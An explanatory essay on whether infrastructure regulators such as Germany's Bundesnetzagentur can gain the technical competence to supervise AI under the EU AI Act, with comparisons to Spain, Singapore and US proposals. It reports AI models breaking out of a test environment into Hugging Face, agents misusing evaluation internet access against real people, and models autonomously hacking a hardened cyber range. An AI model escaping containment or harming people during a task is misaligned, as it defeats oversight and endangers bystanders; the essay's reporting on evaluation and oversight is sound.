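# Can Infrastructure Utility Regulators Acquire the Competence to Supervise Advanced AI?

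## What utility regulators do and what supervising AI requires

A utility regulator is a public agency that oversees network industries such as telecoms, electricity, gas and rail, typically their prices, access, licences or reliability. Britain has Ofgem for energy and Ofcom for communications, most American states have a public utility commission, and Germany has a single agency, the Bundesnetzagentur (Federal Network Agency), for telecoms, post, energy and rail. Some of these agencies now also have duties over artificial intelligence. In the clearest case, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced on 29 July 2026 that it had become a market surveillance authority under the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Such an authority checks whether products on the market comply with EU law and can order them corrected or withdrawn.

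Whether such an agency can become competent to supervise AI depends on what it has to supervise. An AI model is a trained program, such as the large model underlying a chatbot. An AI system is a product or service built on one or more models, such as the chatbot or a tool for screening job applicants. The AI Act calls a model that can perform many different tasks, and that companies can build into many systems, a general-purpose AI model. Checking a hiring tool differs from checking the large model underneath it, and in the EU different bodies often do the two jobs.

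### Why utility regulators exist, and who works in them

The economic case for utility regulators starts from natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply all the demand in a market more cheaply than two or more firms could. Two sets of power lines down the same street, for example, cost nearly twice as much as one set and bring no extra electricity. Competition therefore does not hold the price down, so the state sets it instead.

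Two further reasons usually accompany this one. The service is essential, so a household cannot punish a bad electricity company by going without. Firms also often have to share the network, so somebody has to set the terms. A train operator runs on somebody else's track, a new phone company has to reach the old company's customers, and two radio transmitters on the same frequency in the same place ruin each other's signals.

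Price control is where much of the work lies. In its standard form the regulator calculates

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (allowed rate of return × value of the company's assets)

and the company disputes every term. For a grid company with €10 billion of assets, half a percentage point on the rate of return is worth €50 million a year, which pays for a great many lawyers. The regulator's own staff are what one would expect from this. They are mostly lawyers, economists and accountants, with engineers who know power grids, telephone networks or radio. The engineering is real, but it is particular. A radio engineer can track down a faulty transmitter that is jamming an airport, and nothing in that training helps with finding out whether a language model can break into a company's computers.

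### Five tasks in supervising an AI model

A body that supervises an AI model has to obtain information, test the model, judge the developer's safety argument, detect and investigate incidents, and order a remedy that it can defend.

Utility regulators have information powers, which are legal rights to compel a company to hand over documents or data, answer questions, run tests or admit inspectors. They have used these powers for decades to examine maintenance records and cost accounts. An AI developer's equivalent records are its training records, internal test results and logs of how people use the model. The regulators' legal experience carries over well enough, but the new difficulty is knowing which records should exist and noticing when one is missing.

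Model evaluation, which means testing a model to find out what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold, has much less of a counterpart in utility work. Engineers design a power line to have a certain capacity, but a model's ability to hack comes out of training, and the developer has to discover it by testing, much as an outsider would. Results also depend on the test conditions, so they are nearly useless without a description of the set-up. A model may fail at a task when it has one hour and succeed when it has ten, or fail until somebody gives it better tools.

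The supervisor also has to assess the developer's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This means deciding whether the evidence supports the conclusion. If a developer argues that its model is safe to release because it could not mount a serious cyberattack, one good test can refute that by showing that it could. If the developer instead concedes that the model could mount one but argues that safeguards stop the public from using it that way, the same test doesn't settle the question, and the supervisor needs evidence about the safeguards. Officials who have scrutinized a water company's investment plan have done a broadly similar exercise, though with very different evidence.

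Incident reporting looks more familiar, because electricity regulators already deal with blackout reports. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, contains the current deadlines. They apply to providers (the companies that put a system on the market under their own name) of high-risk AI systems, which face the Act's heaviest requirements because people use them in areas such as hiring or education. A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The authority must then act within seven days.

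A utility regulator can notice a blackout without being told, but an AI supervisor that hears of incidents only when companies choose to publish them is not detecting them itself. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

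The regulator's remaining task is to impose a remedy, which may be a fine or an order to fix, restrict or withdraw the model. Companies fight such decisions, and a utility regulator's lawyers are used to that. They still need a colleague who can defend the regulator's technical findings. For example, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to send a model developer preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer before fining it. The engineers who trained the model may well help write that answer.

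### Three levels of competence

These tasks require technical evaluation capacity, meaning the staff, computing power, access and methods needed to run model evaluations or judge those run by others. Agencies can have more or less of this capacity, and it is useful to distinguish three levels.

Staff at the *understanding* level can read another body's evaluation and say what it measured, under what conditions, and how far to rely on it. Staff at the *repeating* level can run the same evaluation themselves and check whether they get the same result. Staff at the *designing* level can build a new evaluation for an ability or danger that nobody has yet measured properly, which includes deciding what would count as success.

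An agency that understands evaluations but cannot run them could still judge safety cases, investigate many incidents and defend its orders in court, provided that someone it trusts has done the testing. To test a model itself, it must at least be able to repeat an existing evaluation. Once every new model passes that evaluation, it no longer separates strong models from very strong ones, and somebody has to design a harder one.

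### What designing an evaluation takes

The UK AI Security Institute works at the level of designing. An AI security institute is a government body that tests advanced models but usually cannot order changes. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the UK government described the British institute's testing team as the biggest of any government-backed AI body. In December 2026 the institute published results from Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built.

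The AI Security Institute uses simulated networks called cyber ranges to measure whether a model can carry out an entire attack alone. Experts set up the computers and services so that an attacker has to work through a chain of steps from a first foothold to the goal. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an earlier range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy has stronger security controls. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range also has no deliberately planted route in, so a model had to find one the designers had not planned.

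Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took about 15 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with about 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its ranges before. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", the company's label for the most dangerous level of hacking ability.

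The test conditions limit what this result proves. The institute ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out. A regulator competent at understanding could draw the right conclusions from the report. Developers can no longer argue that models of this class are unable to break into a hardened network, so any safety case for releasing them has to rest on the safeguards, which this test did not measure. The test also leaves open how the models would fare against an alert defender.

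That much takes a careful reader with some background in security. Repeating the test takes far more, but little of the extra is money for computing. If the median is a fair guide, the 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 in usage. Access is harder to get. A regulator would need the range, and it would need the developer to supply a version of the model without safeguards, which no ordinary customer can get. The institute had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs of that length do not fit end to end into four days, so the staff must have run several copies of the network at once and needed engineers to keep them all working.

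The institute spent five months designing the test with SpecterOps, a specialist security firm, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. To do the same, an agency would have to employ or borrow people who know how companies defend their networks in practice and how intruders get past those defences, as well as people who know how to get the best performance out of a model. Both Astra models beat the test on their first attempt, although the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer," according to its chief executive, Henry de Zoete.

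Evaluators also have to keep their tests from hurting anyone. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents (models acting by themselves over many steps) had used the internet access it gave them during a cyber evaluation to take action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists what the institute changed before resuming most of its testing around the start of October: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of every evaluation, and a rethink of how it designs tests and the environments they run in. Several of its teams worked on the changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute has the country's best evaluators and still got this wrong, and a utility regulator that began running such tests would face the same hazard with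 less experience.

### Who supervises what under the EU AI Act

Whether a national regulator in Europe needs to go that far depends on which models and systems it legally oversees. Under the AI Act, the Commission oversees general-purpose AI models through its AI Office, while national market surveillance authorities oversee most AI systems.

Model developers' obligations began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, require changes and impose fines. For an evaluation, it may ask for the same depth of access as the developer's own employees have. Its resources are modest by comparison, with 36 staff in the evaluation unit according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

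At the national level, for example, the Bundesnetzagentur supervises AI in radio equipment and certain systems used in workers' management, critical infrastructure and education. Within those areas, it also enforces the Act's prohibitions and transparency rules. Other German authorities supervise AI in the sectors they already oversee, such as finance.

In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the EU and its member states divide the supervision of AI systems. Under the original Article 75, the AI Office could supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and the general-purpose model it was based on. The amended article gives the AI Office exclusive competence over those systems, including when the model and the system were developed by two companies in the same group. It also covers AI systems that form part of a very large online platform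 or search engine, a category that EU law limits to services with at least 45 million users in the Union.

National authorities still supervise safety components in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and gas supply, even when one company makes both the model and the system. This exception bears directly on utility regulators. National authorities also still supervise AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, and certain uses of AI in policing, border control, finance and the courts.

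| Model or system | Supervisor after the Omnibus |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose AI model | AI Office |
| A chatbot from the company that developed its model | AI Office, exclusively |
| An AI feature of a very large online platform | AI Office, exclusively |
| A hiring tool that a company builds on another firm's model | National market surveillance authority |
| A safety component in an electricity grid, whoever developed the model | National market surveillance authority |
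| AI in radio equipment | The national authority for that product (in Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur) |
| AI that a bank uses to decide on loans | Usually the national financial supervisor |

A national utility regulator with an AI mandate may therefore have little authority over the most advanced models. The companies that develop them also sell the best-known products built on them, and the European AI Office is now responsible for both. In *AI Act*, a web page of guidance for companies, the Bundesnetzagentur acknowledges that general-purpose models such as large language models fall under the AI Office.

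A national authority still has indirect ways to act. If it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model inside, it can ask the AI Office to get that information, and the AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. If an authority suspects that a company under the AI Office's exclusive supervision is breaking the rules, it can send a reasoned request, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. Four months is slow in a field where barely seven months separated the first success on the institute's easy network from the first on its hardest. The AI Office can also ask a national authority to carry out an inspection on its behalf, and can borrow that authority's experts if the authority agrees. A regulator with good technical staff could therefore matter more in practice than its formal powers suggest.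 Even writing a reasoned request requires staff who can understand the suspected breach.

### More time, and a standard for the staff

The Omnibus also postponed the most demanding part of the national authorities' work. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for high-risk AI inside regulated products will start on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027. The prohibitions and the transparency rules already apply.

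The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two reasons for the delay in its recitals: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities. Both complaints were fair. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records in its latest update that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems by October 2026. Member states had until August 2025 to name a single point of contact, but only eight had told the Commission of one by March 2026, according to a parliamentary briefing cited by 高. The new dates give the Bundesnetzagentur about 16 months between taking up its role and the start of the high-risk rules.

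Article 70 of the Act requires member states to give the authorities adequate money, people, technical resources and infrastructure by then. Each authority must have enough "permanently available" personnel who between them have an "in-depth understanding" of AI technologies, data and computing, and who also know data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and law. Hardly anyone knows all of that, so in practice each authority needs a team. Because the staff must be permanently available, a regulator probably could not comply by hiring consultants for each case.

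The article gives no headcount and does not define "in-depth". Of the three levels of competence, it requires understanding, but not the ability to repeat or design an evaluation. That may be a sensible standard for a regulator whose cases mostly involve hiring tools and grid software. The standard is weakly enforced. Member states must review their authorities' needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether resources are adequate, with the next report due in August 2027. Germany has added its own check. An amendment in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), a committee report on the German implementing law, requires the government to review the whole arrangement within three years and ask the authorities whether they have the money, technology and staff they need.

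## The case for extending an existing regulator

The German government chose the Bundesnetzagentur because it already existed, had powers over companies nationwide and knew how to check products against EU law. The agency lacked the knowledge to evaluate AI models, but the government expects it to acquire that knowledge sooner than a new regulator, which would first need offices and a director.

### Why Germany did not build a new agency

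Germany's federal government considered creating a single new authority for all AI systems, possibly through a treaty involving the sixteen states. It rejected the idea mainly because the process would have taken longer than the EU's deadline allowed, according to its bill to implement the EU regulation (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, March 2026).

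The bill reached the Bundestag seven months after the deadline of 2 August 2025, and the law took effect almost a year late, even without a new agency. This delay arguably helps the government's case, because negotiating a treaty and then hiring an entire staff would have taken much longer than naming an existing authority. The Bertelsmann Stiftung (2024), a German foundation, had already warned that the slow building of a new authority could endanger AI supervision in its start-up phase. It looked instead at four existing bodies: the cartel office, the federal cybersecurity office, the federal data protection commissioner and the Bundesnetzagentur. It found that the first two lacked the independence that the AI Act requires.

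The government also considered leaving all supervision to the states. It decided against this because companies need the Act to mean the same thing everywhere. A firm that sells the same hiring tool in Munich and Hamburg should not have to build two versions.

The argument most relevant to competence concerns the shortage of AI specialists that the government expects. If several authorities supervised AI, they would compete for the same few people, and each would have to build up its knowledge separately. Ten specialists in one agency might together have all the knowledge that Article 70 of the AI Act requires, but if they were split evenly among five agencies, probably none of the five would have all of it.

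The government used this argument against data protection authorities in particular. The AI Act lets member states put these authorities in charge of supervising AI in policing, border control, the courts and elections. The government objected that the authorities concentrate on fundamental rights and have no experience of product regulation.

That experience matters because the AI Act follows the same pattern as EU law on toys or radio equipment. Before selling a product, the provider documents that it meets the requirements. Inspectors later buy samples anonymously in shops and online, work with customs and online platforms, and examine what they find with testing software or in laboratories. The Bundesnetzagentur already does this for radio equipment. Its staff know how to read a manufacturer's compliance file and get a product off the market, and supervising an AI hiring tool involves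 both.

The data protection authorities disagreed. Their joint conference, the Datenschutzkonferenz, objected in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) that the plan would create the duplication the government wanted to avoid. They would remain responsible for the same police systems under data protection law, and the Bundesnetzagentur would become an additional supervisor. A month earlier, the state authorities had declared that they already had the skills and structures for the work, as the Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte (2025), Berlin's data protection commissioner, reported.

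They have a point about duplication, but giving them the job would have created a different overlap, with two kinds of authority interpreting one product law. The dispute was mostly about jurisdiction and did not settle which side could tell whether a facial recognition system works as well as its maker claims.

### How the law divides the work

Germany's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), known as KI-MIG, makes the Bundesnetzagentur the supervisor of every AI system that the law does not assign to another authority. Authorities that already check a type of product, such as medical devices, also check the AI inside it. BaFin, the federal financial supervisor, supervises the AI that banks and insurers use in their regulated business. An independent chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur handles the sensitive police, border and court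 systems.

One company can have several supervisors. Suppose it sells software that ranks job applicants. If a private employer uses the software, the Bundesnetzagentur is responsible, but if a Bavarian ministry uses it, Bavaria names the authority. If the company also sells banks a tool for deciding on loans, it will also deal with BaFin. If the federal tax administration breaks the rules with its own AI system, the Bundesnetzagentur may act only with the finance ministry's agreement, and the ministry takes over the case if the two cannot agree in time.

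The states did get a role in supervising AI in state bodies. Pawelczyk (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf KI-MIG*, written for the digital industry association Bitkom, warned of a patchwork of 16 regimes. The government had cited this kind of fragmentation as an argument against state supervision in general. The states may delegate these powers to the Bundesnetzagentur, which would reduce the patchwork if enough of them did so.

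Because Germany has so many AI supervisors, the law sets up a coordination and competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur. Any of them can ask it for help with a difficult decision. An inspector who knows machinery but has never examined a machine with a learning component would not need to become an AI specialist, because the centre could lend one. The centre also prepares training and recommendations for inspections, and works towards common answers to legal questions that arise in every sector. According to the bill, the centre's advice has to cover 20 sets of EU product rules, so it makes sense for the supervisors to share one team.

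The centre gives expert help only on request, and an authority that lacks the knowledge to notice a problem may not ask. Its answers are also not binding. In *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz*, Kilian (2026) proposed that state authorities should at least have to explain publicly why they depart from the centre's view. He argued that voluntary coordination among the data protection authorities had often failed to prevent them from diverging.

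Anyone can report a breach of the AI Act to the Bundesnetzagentur's complaints office, which forwards the complaint to the right authority. Other supervisors must send the agency a copy of any complaint they receive directly. The agency should therefore see nearly every complaint about AI in Germany, including those about systems it does not supervise, and could spot a faulty product even if five authorities had each received only one complaint about it.

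The Bundesnetzagentur keeps a non-public register of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure, a task that suits a utility regulator well because it already knows the grid operators. Before a company sells an AI safety component for, say, an electricity grid, it must enter itself and the product in the register. But of the organisations that use such systems, only federal public bodies have to register. A private grid operator does not have to report that it is using a registered product, so the register will list what is for sale but not necessarily where it is in use.

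The agency must also run at least one regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which companies develop and test an AI system with a regulator's guidance before selling it. Small companies, start-ups, universities, university spin-offs and research institutes have priority. The law also requires the Bundesnetzagentur to lend its expertise to the committees that write technical standards for AI. Its staff can learn from both tasks, since in a sandbox they see how developers build and test a system, and on a committee they help decide what a good test is. Kilian doubted that the government had planned any posts for the committee work.

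### What the Bundesnetzagentur has done so far

The Bundesnetzagentur's published AI work consists mostly of advice, and much of it came before the law. Its AI Service Desk offers companies and authorities an online tool for a first estimate of an AI system's risk under the Act, information on European guidelines, and help with training staff. In its July 2026 announcement, the agency said the desk was already running and that it had yet to establish the sandbox. Its president, Klaus Müller, called the agency an "enabler" for everyone who develops or uses AI.

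The nearest thing to technical preparation was a simulation of an AI regulatory sandbox. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026) describes how, from May 2025 to March 2026, the agency, Hesse's digital ministry and the federal data protection commissioner used two start-ups' cases to work through the requirements and procedures of a real sandbox.

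One result was a roadmap for AI in medical devices, which the three partners published in May. It explains how the AI Act and the EU's medical device rules fit together, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of guidance for artificial intelligence in medical devices* (2026). This should help start-ups that have to follow both. The project also gave the agency's staff practice in working with another authority to apply the Act to actual products. But the project was meant to rehearse the procedure, and measuring how well a model performs takes different skills.

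The Bundesnetzagentur has had its full powers since 29 July 2026, but it has little to use them on yet because the high-risk rules have been postponed. Four months is also too short a time to expect many cases. *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, an article on the legal blog Dr. Datenschutz, argues that the data protection authorities usually matter more to a company using AI than the Bundesnetzagentur does.

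### Why industry prefers a large federal agency

Kilian, a board member of the German AI association, which represents more than 650 companies and experts, welcomed the choice of the Bundesnetzagentur in his evidence to the Bundestag's digital committee in March 2026. He argued for a large agency more directly than the government had. He said a federal agency with a wide range of national tasks has more flexibility on pay than state bodies and can offer specialists more attractive work, so it will recruit and keep them more easily. It can also use the same people for its duties under other digital laws.

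The point about the work is plausible. A specialist in a small state authority might see a few AI cases a year and spend the rest of the time on other work, while the default authority for the whole private sector should have a steady supply. Kilian gave no figures for pay, and he compared the agency only with state authorities. An engineer who can evaluate AI models probably also has an offer from an AI company.

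Kilian's best example of a regulator that has extended its work to AI is BaFin. Under its existing rules for banks' risk management, BaFin has experience validating AI components in the models that banks use to estimate credit risk. He expects that BaFin will have to adapt this practice to the AI Act but won't have to start from nothing. BaFin is better evidence for extending an existing regulator than anything about the Bundesnetzagentur, because it is an established regulator that has learned to examine models.

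The example has limits, however, because a bank can later check a credit model's predictions against whether borrowers repaid, while a chatbot's output has no such obvious right answer to check against. Long experience of a sector is also not enough by itself. Kilian noted that the state media authorities have regulated broadcasting for many years but have so far built up little visible technical knowledge of AI.

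Others in German industry also backed the Bundesnetzagentur. Pawelczyk called the split of duties complex but pragmatic, given the deadlines and Germany's federal structure. In July 2026 the TÜV-Verband, which represents companies that test and certify products, welcomed the concentration of supervision at the agency and asked for capacity to be built up quickly. Philipp Hacker, a legal scholar, also said at a Science Media Center briefing that it was "not bad" to give companies something like a one-stop shop.

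Convenience for companies is a legitimate aim, but it is different from competence, and most of these witnesses speak for firms that the agency will supervise or that will sell testing services. Some of their requests could slow the agency's learning. Kilian wants a separate team to run the sandbox, and wants its success measured by how many companies complete the programme, not by how many breaches it finds. He reasons, sensibly, that start-ups will stay away if they think joining invites an inspection. But the sandbox is where officials would learn most about how AI systems fail, and a strict separation could keep that knowledge from the inspectors.

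### Telecoms regulators in other countries

Several other countries have also turned to their telecoms regulators, though for different jobs. In Austria, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, RTR, opened an AI service desk in 2024 to advise companies and public bodies on the AI Act. In Finland, a law in force since January 2026 divides AI supervision among existing authorities. The transport and communications agency, Traficom, is one of the supervisors and the single point of contact.

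In 2024, the Dutch inspectorate for digital infrastructure (RDI) and the Dutch data protection authority jointly advised the government that they should coordinate AI supervision together, while sector inspectorates kept their own fields. In 2025, a Swedish government inquiry proposed that PTS, the post and telecoms authority, take the central market surveillance role. Like the German role, the Dutch, Finnish and Swedish roles consist largely of checking documents and product compliance, and none of them involves evaluating general-purpose models.

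Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has gone much further into technical work. In 2022 it launched AI Verify, a testing framework with a software toolkit, and a year later it made the toolkit open source. A company runs the software on its own AI system and gets a report. The assessment combines a checklist about how the company manages the system with tests of the system itself. A fairness test compares the model's errors across groups, for example whether it wrongly rejects women more often than men. A robustness test alters the inputs slightly, for example by blurring an image, and measures how much worse the model performs. The toolkit also estimates which inputs most influenced a result.

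The first version could test models that classify or predict from tables and images, but not large language models. In 2024 IMDA added a second toolkit, Project Moonshot, to test those. It combines standard benchmarks with tools for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

IMDA shows that a telecoms regulator can help build tests as well as understand those built by others. It is an unusual regulator, however, because it is also responsible for developing Singapore's digital industry. Companies use its tests voluntarily, and IMDA does not use them to decide whether a product may stay on the market. The tests are also far easier than the British AI Security Institute's cyber ranges. They are still relevant to the Bundesnetzagentur, because comparing a hiring tool's errors across groups is close to what the agency will need to do from 2027, and anyone can download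 the software.

### Speed is not the same as ability

Nearly all of the German government's reasons concern speed or tidy jurisdiction. They support giving companies a single point of contact, but they are not evidence that the regulator's staff can evaluate a model. In explaining the budget, the government itself wrote that in-house staff often have broad knowledge but lack specialisation in particular areas of AI. It added that the coordination and competence centre needs outside experts because it could not otherwise interpret the Act's general requirements.

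Other authorities will turn to this centre when they lack expertise. In its early years, a state inspector may ask the Bundesnetzagentur, which then asks a consultant. That is hard to reconcile with Article 70's requirement for permanently available staff. The KI-MIG also lets authorities use outside helpers for technical work during an investigation, and Pawelczyk complained that it sets no minimum qualifications for them. The sandbox may not fill the gap either, because the government's cost estimate for it covers only regulatory guidance, not computing infrastructure or data.

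Defenders of the existing regulator reasonably reply that a new agency would have had to recruit from the same small pool of specialists, and would have lacked the lawyers and inspectors whom the Bundesnetzagentur already employs. The task is also narrower than "supervising advanced AI" suggests, because the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Officials who understand an evaluation and know when to commission one could adequately supervise hiring tools, exam software and grid components.

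The government also expects the agency to need fewer outside experts as its own staff learn, and treats 2026 to 2030 as a build-up and trial period for the sandbox. This forecast depends on the agency getting enough staff. The bill provided for 43 posts, which Kilian thought might be too few. In August 2026, Moraht reported in *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* that the government planned no further posts in the agency's services and platforms area, despite its new duties under the AI Act and other digital laws.

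An authority with too few staff to read every test plan it receives would end up approving some of them unread. Under the law, a company that wants to test certain high-risk systems under real conditions, outside a sandbox, must submit a plan to the authority, and the plan counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days. Kilian welcomed this rule because start-ups cannot wait long for an answer.

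The argument for extending an existing regulator therefore holds only for understanding, the lowest of the three levels of competence, and for fairly ordinary AI systems. Neither the government nor the industry witnesses showed that the agency could repeat a demanding evaluation, let alone design one. The reviews required by the law will provide some evidence of how the arrangement works, but the first may come too early to be useful. The government must complete it by the end of January 2028, about eight weeks after the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems take effect. The three-year review, due by the end of July 2029, will cover about twenty months of cases under those rules.

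## The case for a new specialist agency

The German government rejected the data protection authorities as AI supervisors partly because of their history as guardians of fundamental rights. The Bertelsmann Stiftung had made a milder version of this argument in 2024, warning that AI supervision could conflict with their duty to protect personal data. The federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) objected in the *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* (2026) that the government was generalising. Advocates of a new AI agency apply the same generalisation to the Bundesnetzagentur, which the government chose instead. Its background is in regulating network charges and phone lines, so by the government's reasoning it should struggle to supervise language models.

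The case for a new agency rests on competence and independence. An existing regulator may never learn to assess an AI model. Even an agency that can assess one well may do nothing, because a minister has told it not to act or because it has come to share the industry's views.

### How a first industry shapes a regulator

*New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions in the U.S.* (2020) proposed a separate Digital Platform Agency for companies such as Google and Facebook. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, from 2013 to 2017, wrote it with Phil Verveer and Gene Kimmelman. Verveer was a lawyer who had worked on the government's case to break up the telephone monopoly AT&T, and Kimmelman was a consumer advocate. They argued that existing agencies took their procedures and precedents from the industrial economy, and that detailed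 utility-style rules are too slow for digital markets. The new agency would hire people who know those markets and enforce codes of conduct that companies and outside experts would help to draft.

Wheeler's own agency, the FCC, is an example of the problem. It spent ten years arguing with its opponents over how the law classifies broadband. American communications law, which dates from 1934, separates "telecommunications services", which the FCC may regulate much like a utility, from "information services", which it mostly may not. In 2015 the FCC under Wheeler put broadband in the first category so that it could stop providers from blocking or slowing websites. The agency reversed that decision in 2017 and restored it in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck down the restored classification in January 2025.

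However, the statute caused most of that trouble. A new agency would have faced the same dispute under that statute, while a new statute might have prevented it even with an existing agency in charge. The Bundesnetzagentur is in a better position because it applies the AI Act, which contains no telephone categories.

A new statute doesn't change a regulator's staff. Agencies tend to promote people who are good at the agency's main work, and those people then decide whom to hire and which problems are urgent. A director who spent a career on disputes over grid charges may not see why a chatbot needs a month of testing. This worry about competence is plausible, but the tendency has exceptions, such as BaFin's work on banks' credit models.

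In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the American lawyer Andrew Tutt compared learning algorithms to medicines, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve before a company can sell them. He argued that these algorithms' behaviour is hard to predict or explain, and that they can harm many people before anybody traces the cause. He thought lawsuits come too late, and that regulators who each see only their own sector learn too little from one another's cases. Tutt wanted one expert agency to sort algorithms by how predictable and explainable they are, set standards for them, and approve the most dangerous ones before release.

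The FDA, his model for the agency, mostly judges trials that drug companies have run. Of the three levels of competence, its reviewers have understanding, at a very high standard, and the agency can refuse approval. A specialist agency for AI could work the same way, but it would then depend on companies or other bodies to run the tests.

American politicians have taken up both ideas. Senator Michael Bennet introduced a bill in 2022 for a five-member commission on digital platforms, and a revised version in 2023 extended it to AI. Also in 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a new independent body to license advanced models. But when they wrote the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025, they put the testing programme in an existing department, the Department of Energy. The department, which is not a utility regulator, runs national laboratories with supercomputers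 and staff who are used to handling secrets, so an evaluation programme there could start without buying computers.

### What Spain got by starting early

Spain created a new agency by decree in August 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force. The Agencia Española de Supervisión de la Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA) started work in A Coruña in 2024. The German bill provided for 43 posts. According to Kilian, AESIA had about 55 staff in March 2026, although it had somewhat narrower tasks than the Bundesnetzagentur and a much smaller AI industry to supervise.

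The comparison with Spain undermines the German government's argument that a new authority would take too long. That was true by the time Germany decided, but Spain had begun two years before the EU's deadline. A country that starts early enough can have a new agency about as large as the AI team Germany planned inside an existing one.

Headcount is a poor measure of what the staff can do, though. Nearly ten of the 43 German posts are for support functions such as administration, and an agency of 55 also needs people to run the organisation, so the number of staff who examine AI systems may differ less than the totals. A stand-alone agency also has no radio engineers to lend to its AI team when a case needs one.

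AESIA advises companies, inspects AI systems and can seek penalties, duties similar to those of its German counterpart. Although Spain has this specialist agency, a draft law that the cabinet approved in March 2025 gave parts of the supervision to the data protection agency, the electoral authority and the financial supervisors.

Whether AESIA tests systems itself matters more for competence. Its best-known output so far is a set of guides to the rules for high-risk systems, published in December 2025. They are based on Spain's regulatory sandbox and tell providers how to test and document their own products. The AI Act does not require an authority to have a laboratory. If documents cannot settle whether a high-risk system has violated fundamental rights, another public body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test, and the word "organise" allows the authority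 to hire someone else to run it. The guides are evidence that AESIA's staff and advisers understand evaluations, but not that the agency can repeat a difficult one. After about two years of work, AESIA had therefore not shown clearly more technical ability than the Bundesnetzagentur, even though it was built for the purpose.

AESIA also comes under Spain's digital ministry. A government can found a new agency and keep it close.

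### Capture, and how to recognise it

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator gradually comes to serve the industry it oversees. The best-known account is the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). An industry gains a lot from a favourable rule, while each customer loses a little, so the industry organises and the customers mostly don't. Politicians can offer firms subsidies, barriers against new competitors, or fixed prices, and firms can offer votes and money in return. Stigler concluded that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit.

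One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the 1930s, when railways wanted low limits and farmers wanted high ones. States tended to allow heavier loads if they had many farm lorries, or if their railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less of a threat from lorries. The pattern fits his theory that organised interests influence rules, but it does not show that every regulator ends up working for its industry.

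In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss argued that scholars were diagnosing capture far too easily. They wanted anyone alleging capture to say what the public interest required, and to show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry intended and caused the shift. They also treated capture as a matter of degree, which agencies can limit, and pointed out that firms often want weak rules instead of the kind Stigler described, which protect them from competition.

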